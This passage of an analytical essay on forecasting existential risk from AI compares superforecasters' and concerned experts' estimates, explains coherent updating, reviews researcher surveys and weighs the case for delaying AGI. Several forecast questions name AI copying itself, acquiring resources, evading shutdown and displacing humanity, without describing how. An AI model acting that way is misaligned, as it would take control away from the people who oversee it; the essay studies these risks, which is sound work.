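| "AI writes AI" by 2030 | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Testers find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Economic growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.5% / 0.10% |

Economic growth above 15% a year would be a sign of transformative AI. The concerned group put the probability of such growth at 43%, and the skeptics put it at 2%. If the skeptics adopted the 43% estimate but kept their own estimates of risk with and without such growth, their P(doom) would rise only to about 0.27% (0.43 × 0.5% + 0.57 × 0.10%). If the concerned group adopted the 2% estimate and kept its own estimates of risk, its P(doom) would still be about 20%. Swapping growth estimates would therefore leave the two groups about 20 percentage points apart on P(doom).

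The calculation again combines medians, so it shows only the rough size of the effect. The growth question can also make fast progress look safer than it is, because people have to survive the growth to measure it. One concerned participant said he would be less worried if humanity had survived a year of 15% growth, because AGI would probably have existed for that year without killing everyone. This flaw doesn't support the idea that timelines explain the gap, however, since the skeptics' estimates stayed at or below 1% whichever of these events they imagined.

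The question about testers, which originally named ARC Evals (now METR) or a project with similar aims, was one of the best the project found for bringing the groups together. If the answer were yes, the skeptics' median would rise tenfold, to 1%, because they gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. If it were no, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured by years of AI progress without the dangerous abilities they had expected. Yet learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 points.

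Several obvious questions were even less informative. Learning whether US growth would average more than 4% a year until 2030 had no value for the median member of either group. The most informative question for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030. The skeptics would pay most attention to other superforecasters.

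The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed greatly about the timing of a later milestone than AGI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. One skeptic said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought AGI would take longer to arrive than the concerned group expected, that it would then take time to become misaligned, and that killing everyone would take longer still.

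The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups' forecasts were much closer when they looked a thousand years ahead and counted more kinds of disaster. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one severe outcome from AI over that period, and the median skeptic gave 30%. The outcomes included extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and human well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. The broader list of outcomes explains some of this agreement. When the groups forecast the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. That is a thirtyfold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe by the same date. The longer period probably explains most of the remaining convergence, although the thousand-year question also counted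 low well-being, which can occur without any deaths.

Forecasters' disagreement about risk has very little to do with when they expect human-level AI and a good deal to do with when they expect AI to dominate humanity, but the second date already depends on their views about takeoff and control. Someone who expects people to stay in charge of AGI for four centuries has, in effect, judged that AGI is not very dangerous when it first arrives. Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreement about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond, all of which bear on conditional risk.

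McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, reached a compatible result by another method. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of AI risk, wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews, and asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their probability of extinction. They then compared some of these questions with popular ones from forecasting websites, using a scale on which learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction by 2100 would score 100%. A popular question about when machines would equal human intelligence scored 0.14%, while a question about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%, about 45 times as much.

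A question can score low because its answer has little bearing on risk, or because forecasters are already nearly sure of the answer. The measure weights each answer by its likelihood, so a forecaster who is almost sure that machines will reach human level learns little from confirmation, even if the opposite answer would greatly surprise her. The group was also small and sceptical about AI risk. Even so, the study suggests that forecasting websites focus on the wrong events for estimating danger. Nearly half of the popular questions concerned the acceleration of AI and only 7% concerned harm from it, compared with 36% and 20% of the questions that came from the interviews.

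People who work on existential risk also disagree widely about its size, even though most of them expect AGI soon. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and researchers who planned to attend, and 59 let them publish their answers. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, with individual answers from 2027 to 2045. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

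Respondents who expected AGI sooner had a slight tendency to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so differences in timelines statistically account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Everyone in this group expected AGI before 2060, and correlations tend to be weaker when the dates are similar, so the relationship could be stronger in a more varied group. The survey shows that people who nearly agree about when AGI will come can still disagree about almost everything else that determines total risk.

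Nearly all the summit respondents expected AGI around the 2030s, so their total risk should be close to their conditional risk for AGI in that decade. Their median of 25% is far below the 65% in Lifland's poll for 2030–2040. The questions and the people differed, and some summit respondents did not count every kind of disempowerment. Neither group is representative. One commenter thought the summit's organisers had largely invited people who shared their outlook, and that the guests covered perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. Still, the medians in Lifland's poll look high even for people who work on AI risk.

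### Whether such probabilities are reliable enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers in policy because they consider personal judgement too weak a basis for it. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of millions of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth from the laws of physics, even if no asteroid of that size has struck in recorded history. Forecasters have neither similar past events nor an established theory from which to calculate the chance that AI causes extinction, so they have to rely on personal judgement.

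A good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can judge rare or distant risks. Suppose a superforecaster says 1% for an event whose true probability is 0.01%. If the event doesn't happen, her penalty under the usual scoring rule is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, which is too small to notice among hundreds of ordinary questions. She could overestimate rare disasters a hundredfold and still have one of the best records in the world. Forecasting records also concern the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues report that questions in a leading forecasting project stayed open for 214 days on average, and that most evidence about forecasters' skill comes from forecasts looking no more than two years ahead.

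The sensitivity to wording that Grace and colleagues warned about is another reason to doubt these estimates. When the tournament researchers surveyed the public, asking for odds (such as "1 in 10,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. A commenter under the announcement asked whether expert estimates also depended partly on the format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts there already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter answered that even a thousandfold effect on superforecasters, though smaller than the effect on the public, would change the whole picture. The employee agreed that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities.

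Forecasters have a better reply to critics who want people to stop using such numbers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues that people enter debates about existential risk with beliefs they rarely state, and that a survey makes those beliefs visible even if experts and superforecasters both turn out to be wrong. A government that ignores the risk is also relying on an estimate of it, and nobody can examine an estimate the government never states. The exact figures may also matter less than critics suppose. One skeptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both risks were far too high.

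That last argument works only if the risk is at least about 1%. The median skeptic gave existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance, and some gave it less than one in 100,000. At such low odds, the cost of a policy could easily exceed its benefit, so a government would need to know whether 1% or 0.001% was closer to the truth. Many of the questions from the 2023 project will have answers by the end of 2030, which will show whose view of near-term AI was more accurate. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in a group's forecasts for 2100.

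Forecasts of risk at particular arrival dates are even harder to check than forecasts of total risk. AGI can have only one first arrival date, so at most one of the five answers each person gave in Lifland's poll can be tested, and a single outcome can't show whether 70% was a better estimate than 30%.

Comparisons between dates may still be more reliable than the figures themselves. If the panel's experts overstate the probability of every AI catastrophe tenfold, the true risks by 2100 are 1% with rapid progress and 0.2% with slow progress, and rapid progress is still five times as dangerous. But moving 30 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would then add only about 0.24 percentage points to the total risk, instead of 2.4.

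## How estimates change as evidence arrives

News about AI can change a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it would be, or both. The release of GPT-4 in 2023 made AGI seem closer to many people. But in a debate that year between skeptics and people concerned about AI risk, some of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates because governments and the public had reacted more seriously than they expected.

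A rise in the chance of early AGI and a fall in the risk given early arrival can cancel out in a forecaster's P(doom). Suppose she gives early arrival a 40% chance, with a 30% risk of existential catastrophe if it happens. She gives all other outcomes, including AGI never arriving, a 60% chance and an average risk of 15%. Her total is 21%. A new model then turns out to be more capable and better behaved than she expected, so she raises the chance of early arrival to 60% and lowers the risk given early arrival to 25%. Her total is still 21% (0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 15%), so someone who saw only her P(doom) would not know that she had changed either estimate.

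### The updating rule

Now suppose the same forecaster, with her original beliefs, learns only whether AGI arrives early. If it doesn't, her total falls by 6 points to 15%. If it does, her total rises by 9 points to 30%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities before she finds out, is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 30% = 21%, which is her original estimate.

A coherent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing any new piece of evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If that average were higher than her current estimate, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate. She therefore can't expect new evidence to raise or lower it on average.

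She can still know which direction is more likely. In the example, her estimate has a 60% chance of falling, but the less likely rise would be larger. Carlsmith explains in a 2023 essay on predictable updating that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind, contrary to common belief. A voter who is 99% sure that a candidate has won should be 99% sure that the morning newspaper will make her slightly more confident. The 1% chance of a very large fall balances the 99% chance of a small rise.

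The rule also limits the chance a person can give to becoming much more worried. If the forecaster at 21% thought she had a 60% chance of later reaching 42%, those cases alone would contribute 25.2% to her average, which is more than 21%. In general, a person should give at most a 1/*x* chance to her estimate growing *x* times or more, so at most 50% to it doubling and 10% to a tenfold rise.

This is a strict limit for people who give very low figures. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Reaching 1% would be a 50,000-fold increase, so someone with Thorstad's estimate should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever getting there. If an impressive new model would raise his estimate to 1%, he must have thought such a model almost impossible. Thorstad later called even his own figure too generous, and doubted that estimating AI risk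 makes sense at all. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

Some sceptics say they will take the danger seriously once a leading scientific journal publishes the argument for it. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing in the next few years, and would raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk to 1%, that possibility alone contributes 0.1% to his present estimate, so he can't consistently put the risk any lower today.

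### Why people break the rule

Carlsmith thinks people often break the rule because distant risks don't feel real to them. He imagines someone in 2023 who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If she met such a system, she would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise she would put it at 10%, so her overall estimate should be 42%. But GPT-6 is years away and she feels no alarm, so she says 10%. Or she considers the two cases separately but underestimates how much the capable system would worry her, gives that case 20% instead of 50%, and arrives at 18%. When GPT-6 comes out and is as capable as she predicted, she jumps to 50%.

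In principle, she could lose money this way. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and in 2023 she agrees to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so the deal looks good. Once GPT-6 is out, she values the ticket at $50 but has to sell it for $30. She already knew that GPT-6 would probably be this capable, so its capability alone can't justify the change from $20 to $50.

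People whose estimates of existential risk rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra can check how likely they had thought such a model was, and how high they had thought the risk would be if one arrived. If they had expected Astra to be about this good, either their earlier estimate was too low or they had learned something else, such as how hard its reasoning is to monitor.

When researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, Carlsmith took more seriously the idea that he might be living in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had agreed. He compares this to young men who enlist knowing that trenches are unpleasant and that friends will die, and who are shocked when both turn out to be true.

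Feelings at close range can mislead, however. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith accepts this and calls it a matter of judgement. He usually trusts his later self more because that self will have seen more evidence, and he would also defer to a later self who was less afraid. The updating rule can show that a person's present estimate doesn't fit with her expected future ones, but she still has to decide which to correct.

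A person can also expect to become more worried without being inconsistent. Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith the example of someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after the first mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. She should expect that she will probably see no sign and then raise her estimate to 10%, even though she also expects to survive.

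A person who thinks AGI is likely but only slightly dangerous may be in a similar position. Her worry should grow as AGI gets closer and shrink again if AGI arrives and goes well. This holds only if she can't find out beforehand how dangerous AGI will be, just as the passenger can't hear from a distance whether the waterfall is large. Even then, the increase is limited. The passenger's estimate goes up by 2 points, so if her estimate is 50% after the first mile, she must have changed her mind for some reason other than the missing sign.

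The rule is least useful for tiny probabilities that people make up on the spot. Carlsmith imagines someone who, when pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰, then a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. This ten-billion-fold increase shows only that neither number was a considered belief. Day-to-day swings like those in Carlsmith's own estimate may be similarly excusable, since people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once.

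### What a year without AGI should change

If a year passes without AGI, a forecaster should lower her probability of early arrival. The more likely she had thought AGI was in that year, the more she should lower it. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the forecaster at 21% spreads her 40% chance of early arrival evenly over the four years through 2030. If AGI doesn't arrive and she learns nothing else, her estimates change as follows.

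| No AGI by the end of | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 21.0% |
| 2027 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 2028 | 25% | 18.8% |
| 2029 | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 2030 | 0% | 15.0% |

The first year without AGI lowers her total by only 1 percentage point. Someone who had given AGI a 2% chance of arriving in 2027 would change her estimate even less. The conditional risks of 30% and 15% stay the same, because the absence of AGI doesn't show how dangerous it would be.

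In practice, people learn much more in a year than whether AGI has arrived. During 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, because AI had improved faster than it expected. If the forecaster in the table sees similar progress in 2027 and ends the year estimating a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, her total rises to 22.5%, although AGI has not arrived.

A year in which AI does no great harm is also weak evidence against the view that it will eventually cause a catastrophe. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compares predicting that someone will die one day with predicting the year of death. If the person survives that year, only the second prediction has failed. Likewise, if someone predicted that AI would become dangerous once developers used a certain amount of computing power for training, and developers pass that amount safely, that prediction has failed, but a prediction that AI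 will be dangerous at some point has not.

People who count alarming incidents as evidence have to count their absence too. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. In a given year she expects an 80% chance of a serious incident of AI misbehaviour if it is hard, and 40% if it is easy. After an incident, she should raise the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 67%. After a year without one, she should lower it to 25%. If she instead believes that dangerous systems would behave well until the last moment, so that incidents are equally likely either way, neither an incident nor a quiet year should change her estimate. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher in 2018 say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, which is inconsistent with this way of updating.

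### How published estimates have moved

In April 2021, Carlsmith published an estimate of about 5% for the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Earlier timelines alone can't explain the increase, because even certainty about his timeline premise would have raised the total only to about 8%. He must have raised his estimate of the risk if that premise holds. If he still gave the premise a 65% probability, this conditional risk had about doubled, to more than 15%.

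He confirms in his essay that this was the part he found wrong. His original numbers implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe if machines appeared that could beat people at science, strategy and persuasion. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that. By the updating rule, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate had less than a 50% chance of doubling. He says he may have seen enough new evidence to justify the change, but thinks it more likely that the first figure was wrong. In that case, he argues, it's better to admit the mistake than to hold the new estimate down to stay consistent.

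The longest series of risk estimates comes from AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median researcher in the group's latest survey gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in the previous survey. AI Impacts published the new results in September 2026, when several AI researchers were issuing public warnings, but respondents had answered in December 2024, so nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 can have influenced their answers.

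The new 10% and the 5% from the first survey in 2016 come from different questions, so they don't show that conditional risk has doubled. The 5% is the median answer to a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which assumes that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist. Grace, in *FAQ*, reports that this median was the same in 2016 and 2023. Over those years, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of such machines moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047, with no visible change in how dangerous the typical respondent thought the technology would be. A median can hide some movement, though, because many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

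Round numbers also make the rise from 5% to 10% look larger than it was. The next table compares the last two surveys. The earlier figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance of the same | 16.2% | 18.3% |
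| Concerned about AI spreading false information | 86% | 83% |
| Concerned about AI manipulating public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| Want more safety research | 70% | 72% |
| Want slower AI progress | 35% | 34% |
| Want much slower AI progress | 5% | 9% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. When AI Impacts combined the later survey's three wordings of the extinction question, 51% of researchers gave a risk of at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the combined median would have been below 10%. In the journal version of the earlier survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. Most of the other measures of worry in the table hardly changed, although more researchers wanted progress to be much slower.

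The two surveys also had different respondents. AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading venues, so the list changes each time, and a smaller share replied to the later survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. If that bias is the same each time, it distorts the estimates in both surveys but not the change between them. A fall in the response rate, however, could alter the mix of respondents and shift the estimates even if no individual researcher changed their mind.

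Grace gives good reasons to think that the earlier result didn't come from worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Widening the sample from two publication venues to six in 2023 made little difference to the risk answers.

Earlier timelines probably explain little of the rise in the mean. The date by which respondents gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved another five years earlier, to 2042. But if respondents had shifted 10 percentage points of probability from later to early arrival, the risk from early AGI would have to be 21 points higher than the risk from later AGI to raise the mean by 2.1 points, which is a large gap for a group whose average risk estimate is below 20%. Researchers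 may have become slightly more worried about AGI regardless of when it arrives, or the difference may come from who replied.

Asking the same people twice avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are real but small changes of belief, and 11% of participants lowered their forecasts by more than a full point. But the question was about AI's importance, and a person can raise that forecast without thinking AI is more dangerous.

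The warnings of September 2026 are harder to interpret as revisions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a deadline. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Comparing these figures with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade doesn't show that insiders' estimates are rising quickly, because the figures come from different people answering different questions.

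Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in a TED talk that he and others had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it "might be just in a few years" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). His timeline has shortened, but it is unclear from this quote whether he also thinks AI is more dangerous for a given arrival date.

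*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Estimates of near-term risk rise if AGI seems closer or harder to control, and Christiano's statement doesn't include the figures needed to separate these two effects.

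Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop deep learning, told the BBC the same month that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, so he was accepting a figure as plausible more than calculating one himself. The end of the decade also depends on when he makes the statement. If Hinton repeated it in 2030, it would cover the years to 2040, and the risk by 2036 could have fallen even if the figure was still 10%.

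### What the 2022 tournament's short-range forecasts show

Risk estimates can't yet be checked against events, but some of the same people's other forecasts can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, that had known answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

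| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts. If she treats the four results as a single surprise, the averages give odds of about 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios for all four, as if they were independent, gives about 65 to 1, which is far too strong because the four results largely reflect the same run of progress.

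The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology, because they expected faster progress in both fields. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

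Accuracy also had almost no correlation with how worried participants were about existential risk. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the scores also cover energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so assuming no change matched or beat the typical participant's forecasts. Such questions are a poor test of who would foresee a sudden change.

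A forecaster who has underestimated AI progress has a reason to raise her probability of early arrival, but how much her risk estimate should then rise depends on the risk she assigns to each possible arrival time. The skeptics in the 2023 debate already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, so becoming certain of it would barely change their overall risk estimates, unless they also thought early AI was more dangerous. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel did think early AI was more dangerous, and a forecaster who shared their views but had wrongly assumed slow progress would have to raise her estimate up to fivefold.

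Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do. On the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. The panel and the tournament had different members, so this doesn't show that the same people changed their minds.

None of the AI questions resolved so far tested what happens once AI is as capable as people, where the worried and the sceptical disagree most. A harder test of their timelines comes in 2030, when the tournament will settle whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the outcome will have been nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', and everyone who accepts his judgement will have to replace their overall estimate of existential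 risk with their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives early.

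## Whether delay lowers risk, and where effort does most good

Learning that AGI will arrive late is different from making it arrive late. Patients who wait longer for an operation may survive it more often, because surgeons operate first on the most urgent cases. But postponing an urgent operation would not give that patient the same chance of survival as people who could safely wait. Similarly, forecasters who think late AGI is safer may be picturing a world where AGI is hard to build. If AGI is easy to build, banning it for ten years would not make it hard to build.

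### Late arrival and deliberate delay

Daniel Kokotajlo ran into this problem when he answered elifland's 2022 poll. He had often said that humanity would probably be all right if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, two researchers with longer timelines, were correct about when AGI would arrive. With Cotra's timelines, he would have put his overall risk estimate below 50%. Yet his risk estimates for AGI arriving after 2040 were higher than he expected. Because he thought AGI was close, those estimates also had to cover a scenario he imagined in which North Korea builds AGI after a long ban.

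The gap between a forecaster's risk estimates for early and late AGI doesn't measure the effect of a policy that delays it. Suppose she puts the risk at 70% if AGI arrives in 2030. If it arrives in 2042, she sees a 60% chance that it was late because it was hard to build, in which case she puts the risk at 40%. She sees a 40% chance that it was late because of a ban that a careless government eventually broke, in which case she puts the risk at 80%. Her overall risk for 2042 is therefore 56% (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80%), 14 points lower than for 2030. But a ban that ended that way would raise the risk by 10 points, from 70% to 80%, while a well-enforced pause in which safety research continued might lower it by much more than 14 points.

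The same caution applies to the rest of elifland's poll and to the 2026 expert panel. Their results show how worried people should be if they learn when AGI will arrive. To estimate the benefit of delay, a forecaster has to compare the same world with and without the delay, taking into account how it comes about and what people do with the extra time.

### What humanity risks by waiting

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs the safety research that delaying superintelligence would allow against the other dangers humanity would face in the meantime. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from nearly all other threats. He distinguishes *state risks*, such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from *step risks*, which come with a single event such as the invention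 of a dangerous technology. Superintelligence is a step risk because, once created, it either causes a catastrophe or helps prevent further ones.

McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. For other existential risks he used Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which are about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural disasters and natural pandemics. Together these come to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay spent on alignment research would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

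The comparison is closer once it includes other new technologies. Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over a century, that is still less than 0.1% a year, but the danger would be concentrated in the years when people first gained access to the technology. If superintelligence came first, it might guide humanity through those inventions, leaving one dangerous step instead of several. McAleese doubts that this justifies building superintelligence sooner, because hurrying would leave less time for alignment research. He would rather slow all the dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as defences against disease.

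Delay could also change who builds superintelligence. If computer chips keep getting cheaper during the wait, small teams that can't afford safety staff may be able to build it, and governments will find it harder to monitor so many teams. A war between major powers would make cooperation on safety harder. But genetic engineering might within several decades produce people better able to solve the alignment problem. McAleese thinks these people would speed up AI development too, but might help alignment more, since developers can build AI by trial and error while alignment may require foresight.

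### When further waiting stops being worthwhile

A short calculation shows how long to wait if the only aim is for humanity to survive. Let b be the yearly background risk, and let r(t) be the risk from AGI if developers launch it after t years. Humanity must survive the wait and then the launch, so

chance of survival = e^(−bt) × (1 − r(t))

The first factor is the chance of getting through t years without an existential catastrophe from another cause. Waiting one more year lowers it by a proportion b, the background risk, but safety work during that year raises the second factor, the chance of surviving the launch. If that chance rises from 80% to 81%, the proportional gain is 1.25%. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds b, so the best time to launch is when the two are equal.

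If safety work reduces the risk from AGI by the same proportion every year, the rule gives an exact answer. Let r₀ be the risk today and k the rate at which it falls (0.051 for a fall of 5% a year). The proportional gain from waiting is then kr/(1 − r). Setting this equal to b gives

risk at the best launch time = b ÷ (b + k)

best wait = (1/k) × ln(r₀(b + k)/b)

Suppose AGI launched today would carry a 20% risk, and that this risk falls by 5% a year, to 19% after one year and about 18% after two. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 46 years, by which time the risk from AGI has fallen to 2%. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best wait is just under 4 years, when the risk from AGI is 16%. The next table gives humanity's chance of survival for several waiting times.

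| Wait | Risk from AGI at launch | Survival with 0.1% background risk | Survival with 1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 4 years | 16.3% | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| 20 years | 7.2% | 91.0% | 76.0% |
| 46 years | 1.9% | 93.7% | 61.9% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 90.4% | 36.7% |

When the background risk is high, even a perfectly timed delay gains less than half a percentage point, and a 46-year delay loses 18 points. When it is low, waiting 46 years instead of launching at once gains nearly 14 points. The lower figure is closer to published estimates such as Ord's, which total a little under 0.1% a year for everything except AI. A 1% yearly risk would give humanity only a 37% chance of surviving a century even without AGI. But the background risk could rise sharply just before AGI arrives, if weaker AI systems helped people make biological weapons or caused a war between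 great powers.

Whether delay lowers risk also depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk from AGI. If governments stopped all AI research, including safety research, that risk would not fall and waiting would only add background risk. If the initial risk from AGI is 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if the proportion by which it falls each year is more than four times the annual background risk. McAleese's estimates easily meet the corresponding condition. He expects the risk to fall by one percentage point a year, which increases the chance of surviving AGI by 2% in relative terms at first and about 1% by the end. On those figures, humanity should wait the full 50 years unless the annual background risk exceeds 1%.

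The calculation treats humanity as a single decision-maker. By the same rule, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would want to launch AGI once the risk from it fell to 16%. If humanity as a whole faced a background risk of only 0.1%, it would do better to wait until the risk from AGI fell to 2%. People who face different background risks can therefore disagree about when to launch AGI even if they agree about how dangerous it is.

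### Bostrom's case for moving fast and pausing late

The best waiting time is much shorter if the aim is to lengthen the lives of people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only their interests, an approach philosophers call *person-affecting*. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

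Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone at once, therefore raises life expectancy compared with never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

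The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting could reduce it. To find the best time, Bostrom uses a formula much like the one for humanity's survival:

best wait = (1/k) × ln(r₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁))

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 2.5%, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 0.07%. If m₁ were zero, this would be the earlier formula with individual deaths in place of background risk. Because 2.5% is 25 times the 0.1% background risk, the best time to launch depends heavily on whether the aim is humanity's survival or the life expectancy of people now alive. When AGI carries a 20% risk that falls by 5% a year, someone who cares only about survival should wait 46 years, while someone who cares only about life expectancy should launch immediately.

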